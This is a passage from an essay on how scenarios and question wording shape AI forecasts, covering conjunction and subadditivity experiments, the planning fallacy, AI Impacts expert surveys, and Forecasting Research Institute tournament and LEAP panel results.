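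A critic might still doubt that they went far enough. A world with AGI that learns faster than people and costs less than \$25 an hour should be very good at designing robots and factories. Raising these two steps to 95 per cent each more than triples the result, but only to 1.3 per cent. Even if every condition after the first three were certain, the result would be 3.8 per cent, the product of those three. Anyone who wants a much higher number has to dispute at least one of them, most obviously the 16 per cent for cost. That figure depends partly on the estimate that a human brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP per second, whereas Cotra's lifetime anchor used $10^{15}$, five or six orders of magnitude less. The dispute over ten steps is therefore largely about one premise, and people can bring evidence on it.

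### Several routes and one obstacle

When any one of several projects would be enough, each additional project raises the chance of success rather than lowering it. If five independent projects each have a 50 per cent chance, the probability that all fail is $0.5^5$, or about 3 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent. A list of doubtful projects can therefore justify a confident forecast, as Kokotajlo's list of five was meant to do.

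The result changes if one cause could defeat them all. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an obstacle that stops every project, and that without it they succeed or fail independently as before:

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.5^5) \approx 0.78$$

The obstacle also lowers each project's own chance from 50 to 40 per cent, but this isn't what causes the drop in the total. If each project's chance is 50 per cent with the risk of the obstacle already included, its chance without the obstacle is 62.5 per cent, and the total is still only about 79 per cent.

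Increasing the number of projects from five to ten raises the overall chance of success only from 78 per cent to just under 80, and adding more can't raise it above 80. With five projects, cutting the chance of the shared obstacle from 20 to 10 per cent raises the overall chance to 87 per cent. A forecaster with five sketches should therefore look for an assumption that all five share rather than write a sixth. In Kokotajlo's case, every project relies on some automatic way of telling better candidates from worse ones. If computers can't score the abilities that matter, all five projects are likely to fail.

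The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the chance of each of many routes leads to a large overestimate of the total. If five independent routes each have a true chance of 10 per cent and a forecaster estimates each at 20, the forecaster will put the chance that at least one works at 67 per cent instead of 41. The post notes that people rarely do this calculation explicitly. They just call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that there are many ways for it to happen, and leave the overestimate implicit.

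An outcome can usually be reached by several routes, each with several steps. A project with ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding, but if there are five such projects and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. A story like *AI 2027* is almost certain not to come true in every detail, but readers can infer little from that about the chance of its ending, which other routes may also reach. A convincing story shows only that one route is open, not how many others there are or whether they share an obstacle with it.

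### Steinhardt's third anchor

Logic can show how to combine probabilities, but a forecaster still has to decide how much to trust an imagined scenario when other evidence conflicts with it. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt took up this question in a series of posts. Many of his colleagues forecast future AI from current systems, and others compare it with humans. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) argued for using thought experiments as well. He calls all three "anchors", meaning familiar things from which to reason about unfamiliar ones.

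His argument starts from emergence, the tendency of large systems to behave in ways that small ones don't. This often happens in physical systems, and he expected machine-learning systems to keep acquiring abilities that nobody designed, simply because developers make them larger. If so, someone who looks only at current systems will miss important developments, and a thought experiment may reveal some of them. *ML systems will have weird failure modes* (2022) works through a single thought experiment in detail to show that the method often reveals future risks. This supports using scenarios to suggest what could happen, but not to estimate how likely it is.

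Comparisons with humans were also disputed. In the comments on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, one reader inferred from adversarial examples that neural networks process information very differently from brains. These examples are images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them, although people can't see any difference. Another reader pointed to experiments in which people classified such images, even ones that look like noise, better than chance.

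In a later post, Steinhardt weighted different guides to future AI by how much he trusted them. He gave current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems (things made of many interacting parts) 3, and thought experiments 2. Evolution got 0.5, the economy 0.4, humans 0.3, corporations and biological systems 0.2 each, and non-human animals 0.1. Humans scored low because he gave broad classes more weight than single examples. He took the idea of averaging from successful forecasters, who usually combine several points of view.

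He was mainly criticising people who put nearly all their weight on one anchor. He thought a ratio of 5 to 1 between current machine learning and thought experiments was indefensible in either direction, while his own 2 to 1 and its reverse were both reasonable. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 10 per cent chance of some development from current systems and an 80 per cent chance from a thought experiment. Averaging only these two gives 33 per cent at 2 to 1 and 57 per cent at 1 to 2, compared with 22 per cent at 5 to 1 and 68 per cent at 1 to 5. His advice therefore rules out the most extreme estimates but still allows a wide range.

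Steinhardt also said that if he couldn't strongly rule out a hypothesis from one of his three main anchors after thinking for an hour, he gave it at least a 30 per cent chance of eventually gaining support from the other two. How sensible this is depends on the person, because failing to find a flaw is much stronger evidence when the person knows the field and would probably have noticed one.

A commenter found it hard to give any weights without a specific question, since future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. The commenter thought a general score could even make people reason worse about particular facts. Steinhardt agreed that concrete disagreements are better, but said that people disagree strongly even in the abstract, and that a list of weights quickly reveals this.

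The objection seems right for anyone who wants a probability. A forecaster estimating the price of running a model next year should give nearly all the weight to current systems. But a forecaster in 2022 had few observations of how a system behaves once it can tell whether anyone is watching, and had to rely more on reasoning. Weighting the anchors separately also makes sense only if they are separate sources, which they often aren't. If Norton is right, a thought experiment about AI takes its premises from what people already know, and much of that comes from current machine learning. Kokotajlo's projects, for example, extrapolate from GPT-3 and AlphaStar. A forecaster who averages a forecast based on these projects with a trend line through the same systems counts some of the evidence twice.

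## Experiments on how imagining an event changes its judged likelihood

A forecaster who gives weight to a thought experiment needs to know whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s. They usually ask one group to imagine an outcome, then compare that group's estimates of the outcome's likelihood with those of a group that imagined something else or nothing.

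### An election, an arrest and an invented disease

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match, but the two groups' predictions of the team's wins and losses didn't differ.

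Carroll had some students explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and their answers were no different from those of students who only imagined it. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an outcome leads people to believe in it, because they build up causal connections. Carroll instead attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

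In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter had people imagine themselves winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) reports that participants came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Gregory's team also asked homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television. About 47 per cent of them later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of those who had only heard about its benefits. But subscribing isn't a probability judgment, and imagining cable television may simply have made people want it.

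If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, an event that is hard to imagine should seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues tested this on students with an invented disease. In one version the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and in the other they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also imagined having the disease. Imagining it raised students' estimates of their own risk when the symptoms were easy to picture and lowered them when the symptoms were hard to picture.

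The second result of the disease experiment suggests that laypeople who try to picture how an AI system would run a laboratory, and can't, will judge it less likely to happen. Their failure to picture it should hardly change their estimate.

Later experimenters found that imagining events in one's own life, such as social encounters, also makes them seem more likely, and that imagining an event repeatedly strengthens the effect. There is much less evidence that trying to imagine an event makes it seem less likely when the event is hard to imagine.

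### A Soviet invasion at a forecasting congress

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. By the conjunction rule, the two events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the forecasters gave the combination more than three times the probability.

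Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, found smaller differences on two other questions. The estimates are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Respondents | Outcome | Outcome alone | Cause added | Estimate for outcome alone | Estimate with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations | No cause given | Invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
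| Forecasters | 30 per cent fall in US oil consumption | No cause given | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| 245 students | Flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Anywhere in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

They thought the effect was smaller for oil because a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them adds little.

Another of their experiments indicates that the causal link matters. They told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men, and asked which was more probable. 58 per cent chose "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" over "has had one or more heart attacks". The share making this error fell to 29 per cent when the man over 55 was someone else, Mr G., whose age had no link to Mr F.'s heart attacks.

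Tversky and Kahneman used a version that asked for percentages to test whether the students had instead judged how likely a heart attack is for a man over 55. Students who made the error estimated on average that 45 per cent of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A new group estimated that 59 per cent of the men over 55 had had one. Since the second figure is clearly higher, the first group can't simply have swapped one question for the other. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the conditional estimate, here the share of men over 55 who have had a heart attack, and don't lower it enough.

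Forecasts based on imagined projects can suffer from the same error. A reader of Kokotajlo's scenario forms a strong impression of how likely transformative AI would be if developers had the computation. The reader may then overestimate the chance that developers both get the computation and build transformative AI with it.

However, the forecasters in Istanbul may not have been irrational. Each saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. Those who read about Poland may have noticed a route to a diplomatic break that the other group overlooked, in which case the other group's estimate was too low. Neither event happened in 1983, but we can't tell from one year whether 0.14 or 0.47 per cent was the better estimate.

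Many researchers have reproduced the conjunction effect, but they disagree about what it means. Critics argue that people understand words such as "probable" or "and" in an everyday sense that doesn't follow the rules of probability. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer claimed that many such biases disappear when people are asked for frequencies, such as a number of people out of 100. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, and sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with his wish to discredit the earlier findings.

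Misunderstood words can't explain every conjunction error. Tversky and Kahneman offered 260 students a bet on a die with four green and two red faces, without mentioning probability. The students chose a sequence of colours and would win \$25 if it turned up within 20 rolls. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another added a green to the front of it. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it has a larger share of green, the more common colour. Of the students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, as did 62 per cent of those who made a hypothetical choice. In 2001 Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and still found conjunction errors in some versions that used frequencies.

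### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it, and the judged probability of $A$ as against $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

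where $s$ is the support. The theory's main assumption is that "unpacking" a description, by listing specific ways in which the event could happen, usually increases its support.

Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and each has a support of 2 when named. A person judging the first outcome compares it with "anything else". If this vague phrase has a support of 3, instead of the 4 that the other two outcomes would have if named, the person gives the first outcome a probability of 2/(2 + 3), or 40 per cent. The same happens with the other two, so the three probabilities add up to 120 per cent. Psychologists call such judgments subadditive, because people give the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts. With only two outcomes, the formula makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

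Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested both predictions on a case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. They asked 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University to each estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 per cent for dying in hospital, 26 per cent for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 per cent for living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, yet the estimates add up to 164 per cent. In Toronto, 149 medical students each estimated the probability either that the patient would survive his hospital stay or that he would die during it. The averages were 78 and 21 per cent, a total of 99.

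This last result makes it less likely that people simply exaggerate whatever an experimenter asks about. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint. Tversky and Koehler ruled out hints in another way. They had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

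In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half divided 100 per cent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The physicians with the short list gave 50 per cent to "none of the above", while those with the long list gave a total of 69 per cent to the three added conditions and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

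The two experiments suggest different causes. A list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, as it may have done for the physicians who hadn't thought of appendicitis, and this can correct an estimate that was too low. It can also draw attention to a possibility they already knew about, such as the chance that the patient in the heart attack case would live for more than ten years. If the other outcomes stay vague, the extra attention adds no information and makes the estimate too high.

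Kokotajlo's scenario describes success in detail, through five projects, but mentions failure mostly in general terms. Suppose a reader starts with a support of 3 for success and 3 for failure, and the five descriptions raise the support for success to 5. The reader's probability of success then rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Five equally detailed accounts of how the projects could fail might bring it back to 50. Whether that would improve the estimate depends on how much of the increase came from possibilities the reader hadn't considered and how much from added attention to success, which the formula doesn't distinguish.

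### When more detail lowers the estimate

In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that unpacking an event often makes it seem less likely, especially when the details are already easy to bring to mind. They argue that a longer description is harder to process, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Details that are hard to believe can also make an event seem less likely. Other researchers found that students gave death from a natural cause a lower probability when the description listed natural causes that seemed improbable.

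Attaching numbers to the details can have a similar effect. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) ran thirteen experiments in which people learned the probabilities of the separate pathways to an outcome. Each pathway is less likely than the outcome itself, and seeing these low figures made people judge the outcome less likely. For example, a reader told that five independent projects each have a 10 per cent chance of success may well guess that the chance of at least one succeeding is much lower than the actual 41 per cent.

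In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz describe conditions under which people's estimates for a full set of outcomes add up to less than 100 per cent. They explain these low totals by how people gather evidence for each outcome, as support theory does for totals above 100 per cent. A person who finds hardly any evidence for any outcome may give them all low probabilities.

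So a vivid account of one plausible route probably raises a reader's estimate, but a technical list of unlikely routes, each with its own small probability, may lower it.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Companies and governments pay consultants to run scenario exercises, partly to make planners less confident in a single view of the future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of forecasts from political experts, tested such exercises for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Econlib (2006), he had experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and Japan's economy.

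Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. They had also raised their estimates for events that never happened, so their forecasts became less accurate.

Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. Foxes generally forecast better, but in this exercise foxes forecasting in their own speciality went wrong most. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios and so kept their estimates down. A plausible explanation is that specialists can fill in each scenario with realistic detail, and open-minded specialists take the detailed scenarios seriously.

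Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are a mistake whatever happens to Canada. The loss of accuracy is less certain, because it depends on how history turned out in two cases. In 1995 Quebec rejected sovereignty by about one percentage point. If slightly more people had voted for it and Canada had broken up, experts who had taken the scenarios seriously would have looked perceptive.

### Plans that finish too early

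People also rely on stories when they plan their own work. As a result, they expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks have taken longer. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy, and the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied it in experiments published in 1994.

In one study, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. On average, they predicted 34 days but took 55, and only about 30 per cent finished by their predicted date. They had also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 49 days, still less than the actual average.

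In another experiment, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About three-quarters of their thoughts were about their plans, and fewer than a tenth were about their own past experience. A plan leads step by step to completion, and most possible interruptions are unlikely on their own, so the student has no particular reason to include any of them. In support theory's terms, the student has described finishing on time in detail but left finishing late as a vague remainder.

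Observers who predicted how long another student would take made the opposite mistake. They paid more attention to that student's past delays and tended to expect completion later than it came. Staff at an AI company who forecast their own next system are in the planner's position, and an outside critic is closer to the observer's. Which of them has the better forecast depends on the case, but the staff have reason to check whether their forecast is too early, and the critic whether theirs is too late.

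### What reduces these effects

In the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman greatly reduced conjunction errors by changing the questions. Students made this error if they gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one.

| Version of the question | Students making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many are over 55 | 31% |
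| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many are over 55 | 11% |

Gigerenzer is therefore right that frequencies help, because counting men makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. But the remedies Tversky and Kahneman tried on their best-known problem worked much less well. It describes Linda, whose personality suggests she is a feminist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many people still chose the feminist bank teller after reading an argument for the right answer or when they had to bet. Frequencies are also less natural for events that can happen only once, since 100 versions of the next ten years are harder to picture than 100 men in a survey.

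Imagining a second outcome often reduces the bias from imagining the first. In experiments published in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman had people explain one hypothetical outcome and then another. The second explanation reduced the bias from the first, even when the two outcomes weren't opposites, but explaining a far-fetched alternative hardly helped.

The planning fallacy is harder to correct this way. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues reported in 2000 that people could write a pessimistic scenario for a task, but found it implausible and disregarded it in their predictions. In the 1994 experiments by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, merely remembering past tasks didn't help much either. Students' predictions were about right on average when they recalled how early or late they usually finished and then described how the present assignment could turn out the same way. Apparently people use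 their past record only when they work it into their scenario for the current task.

Tetlock's experts also imagined alternatives, yet their estimates got worse, perhaps because they had to judge many outcomes. Someone answering a single yes-or-no question has to lower the probability of one answer when they raise the other's, but an expert who considers many outcomes one at a time can raise the probability of all of them.

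An obvious fix is to scale the estimates so that they total 100 per cent. For the average expert on Canada, this would mean dividing each estimate by 1.58, which turns 30 per cent into 19. Scaling wouldn't undo the effect of the scenarios if they had made some outcomes more vivid than others. The Stanford physicians knew that their estimates should total 100 per cent, but their probability for gastroenteritis still depended on how many other conditions were on the list.

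Redelmeier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail and listing the specific alternatives to whatever outcome a physician has in mind. Listing alternatives affects decisions as well as estimates. They gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and a headache. When the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 per cent of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent when it also named four more serious conditions. The recommendation is sensible, but the researchers didn't test whether it makes physicians more accurate, and a long list of improbable alternatives could make them less accurate.

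### From students and short texts to specialists and long scenarios

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the forecasts of people who read an AI scenario with those of people who didn't. Researchers could easily run one by randomly assigning people to read *AI 2027*, or an equally detailed story in which progress slows down, or both, or neither. If the forecasts covered the next year or two, the researchers could also check which group was most accurate. Until someone does this, researchers have to infer how AI scenarios affect readers from experiments on other topics.

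The evidence that specialists are affected is fairly good. Besides the forecasters in Istanbul, the physicians and Tetlock's experts, it includes professional options traders, whom Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) studied in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*. The traders priced gambles with known odds at exactly their expected value, so they had no trouble with the arithmetic. But when the outcome depended on future stock prices, their prices departed from expected value in a way that Fox and colleagues attribute to subadditive probabilities. In another experiment, 32 men experienced in planning searches judged a fictional case of a missing person. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more likely that he was outside it than did those who considered specific ways he could still be inside.

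Statistical training helps mainly when the question makes the error easy to see. In the percentage version of the health survey, 28 per cent of advanced Stanford students who had taken statistics made the conjunction error, compared with 65 per cent of students who had not. But when people see only one version of a question, as the forecasters did, they have nothing to compare it with. Readers of an AI scenario are usually in this position, because they don't know what they would have predicted without the story.

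The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI forecasts. The forecasters gave the events they judged probabilities below half a per cent, whereas people often give transformative AI probabilities of tens of per cent. Multiplying 50 per cent by 3.4 would give more than 100 per cent, but one can apply the change in odds instead. Mentioning the invasion of Poland multiplied the odds of a break in relations by about 3.4, which would raise 50 per cent to 77, and mentioning the earthquake multiplied the odds of the flood by about 1.4, which would raise 50 per cent to 59. Nobody has shown that the effect on odds stays the same for more likely events, so these figures give only a rough idea of what is possible.

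A scenario's length could make its outcome seem either more or less likely. Most of the experiments used a sentence or a short paragraph, while *AI 2027* takes hours to read. Keeping other possibilities in mind takes effort, and experimenters have found that people's probabilities add up to even more when they have to attend to something else while judging. A long, absorbing story may have the same effect. But a long text also gives a knowledgeable reader more chances to find a step they don't believe, and if Redden and Frederick are right, its complexity may make the outcome seem less likely.

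A long scenario can also include arguments, and a reader who raises their estimate because of a good argument has not made a mistake. *AI 2027* comes with research supplements that argue for its assumptions, while the scenario about the invasion of Poland came with no such argument. An experiment on AI scenarios would therefore also need a group that reads the arguments without the story. Only the difference between this group's estimates and those of people who read both could be attributed to the storytelling.

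## Surveys and tournaments on what people expect AI to do

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has run a simpler experiment on how descriptions affect forecasts since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do all human work, and randomly gives each respondent one of two wordings of the question. The answers to the two wordings differ by decades, even though neither wording tells a story.

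### Every task or every occupation

The first wording is about "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second is about "full automation of labor", the point when someone could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it.

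In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents given the second wording, unlike those given the first, also begin by considering particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and naming one that they expect to be among the last to be automated.

The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. Most of the 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

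| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | about 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. For any year,

$$P(\text{every occupation}) \geq P(\text{every task})$$

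and the second column of dates should be no later than the first. No respondent has contradicted themselves, because each saw only one wording. But random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance, so the researchers as a whole don't have one consistent view that both questions bring out.

AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent responded, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, who publish less than they used to. That might make both dates too late, but it can't explain the gap between them. AI Impacts isn't sure what does, but suspects that the definitions and how the questions were asked contribute.

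One plausible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of a machine with general ability, while the second wording makes them think of a specific job, such as surgeon, because they have just named the occupation they find hardest to automate. If so, this is another case in which more detail makes an outcome seem less likely, as Redden and Frederick found. Nobody has tested this explanation separately from the difference in definitions.

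Asking when AI will be able to do "every" task creates another problem, because the date depends on the few hardest tasks. Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee avoided this by asking people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could do. They reported the results in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which shares its title with the lay summary of Bio Anchors. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of AI reaching 90 per cent of tasks in 25 years and 99 per cent in 50 years, which allows as much time for the last nine percentage points as for reaching 90 per cent.

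AI Impacts varies the format of the answer too. Some respondents name the years in which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent, while others give the chance for preset years. The second format tends to produce later dates. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement calls. If a respondent gives full automation less than a 50 per cent chance by the last year on the form, the date when it reaches 50 per cent comes from the fitted curve, so a figure like 2098 depends partly on the analysts' choices. The two wordings produce closer dates for a 10 per cent chance. In the 2023 survey, the chance reached that level in 2027 for every task and in 2037 for every occupation.

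The size of the gap should worry a forecaster who relies on one imagined situation. A change of wording moves the AI researchers' date by 56 years, while Kokotajlo's scenario, with its projects and arithmetic, moved Cotra's median by six to ten. A forecaster may give one date in response to a story about a system that "can do anything a worker can" and the other in response to a story that follows a plumber through a working day. Forecasters can at least answer both questions and then make the answers consistent, although the inequality doesn't show which answer has to change.

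Changes in the forecasts over time may be more informative than the dates, since AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly the same. Between 2016 and 2024, the date by which AI researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 19 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 40 years earlier, despite a rise in 2022.

### Four AI questions from a 2022 tournament

Nobody can check those dates yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By the time FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those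 concerned what AI systems could do, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

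One such unlikely row would prove little. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But they aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four scores. If the four results always came together, the chance could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the experts. Even on this generous reading, the superforecasters were badly surprised, though the experts did somewhat better.

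The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected \$3.50, but it cost \$7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters didn't underrate technology in general. The climate questions depended on companies building expensive plants, whereas the AI questions depended on what the best system could do once. That may explain the difference, though six questions are too few to establish it.

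Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen and slow trends that continued. Forecasters who did well on these short-term questions were no more likely than others to rate the long-term risks as high or low. So the experts' better results on AI don't show that they are right about AI in 2100.

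### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

FRI now surveys a larger group every month through a project called LEAP, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). LEAP began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

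In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI system would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33 per cent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. That score counts for 2026 under the question's rules, so the median expert's forecast for that year was already too low around the start of the year.

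The experts' miss looks smaller given how few problems the section had. A reader of the FRI post noted that there were only 15, and that GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel received the question, the four best models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a 14 per cent chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5 per cent of the time. Since the question counts the best result from many models, the chance that at least one would get such a lucky score was higher. The experts underestimated the top score, but 15 problems are too few to show how much they underestimated the model's ability.

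A forecast from spring 2026 points the same way, using a different measure. METR's 80 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model completes four times out of five. The longest horizon for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was about 20 minutes short of the two forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

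The panel has revised its views only slightly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such small changes are sensible if participants think benchmark scores are weak evidence of AI's effects on society, but they could also mean that participants keep revising too slowly.

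Wording matters in LEAP as well. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical work, requires the system to do 90 per cent of the tasks in each occupation, and lets it cost up to five times as much as a person. This is a much lower standard than AI Impacts', which requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than people. Yet the median expert gives LEAP's system an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Removing that condition by interpolation puts the 50 per cent date at about 2057, some fifteen years later than AI Impacts' date for the harder standard. The comparison is rough, because the two groups differ and LEAP asks when most panellists will agree that the system exists. Even so, any quoted "experts' date for AGI" depends on the question as much as on the experts.

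### Choosing among written scenarios

In LEAP's first survey, participants read three imagined scenarios for the world at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and household robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though not as fast as most people. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The moderate scenario falls between these two. Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and slow progress a 28 per cent chance, leaving 49 per cent for moderate progress.

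The question had actually asked something else, namely what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance, and expects 80 per cent of the panel to recognise it if it comes and 10 per cent to claim it if it doesn't. The right answer for this expert is

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24$$

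A second expert gives rapid progress half that chance and trusts the panel less, expecting 60 and 20 per cent:

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.24$$

They give the same answer even though they disagree about AI by a factor of two. FRI corrected its wording after readers objected. It had a good reason for asking indirectly, because in 2030 it can count panellists' answers, while people may still argue about which scenario came true. But at least one participant later said he had misread the question, and others may have too, so the 23 per cent is hard to interpret.

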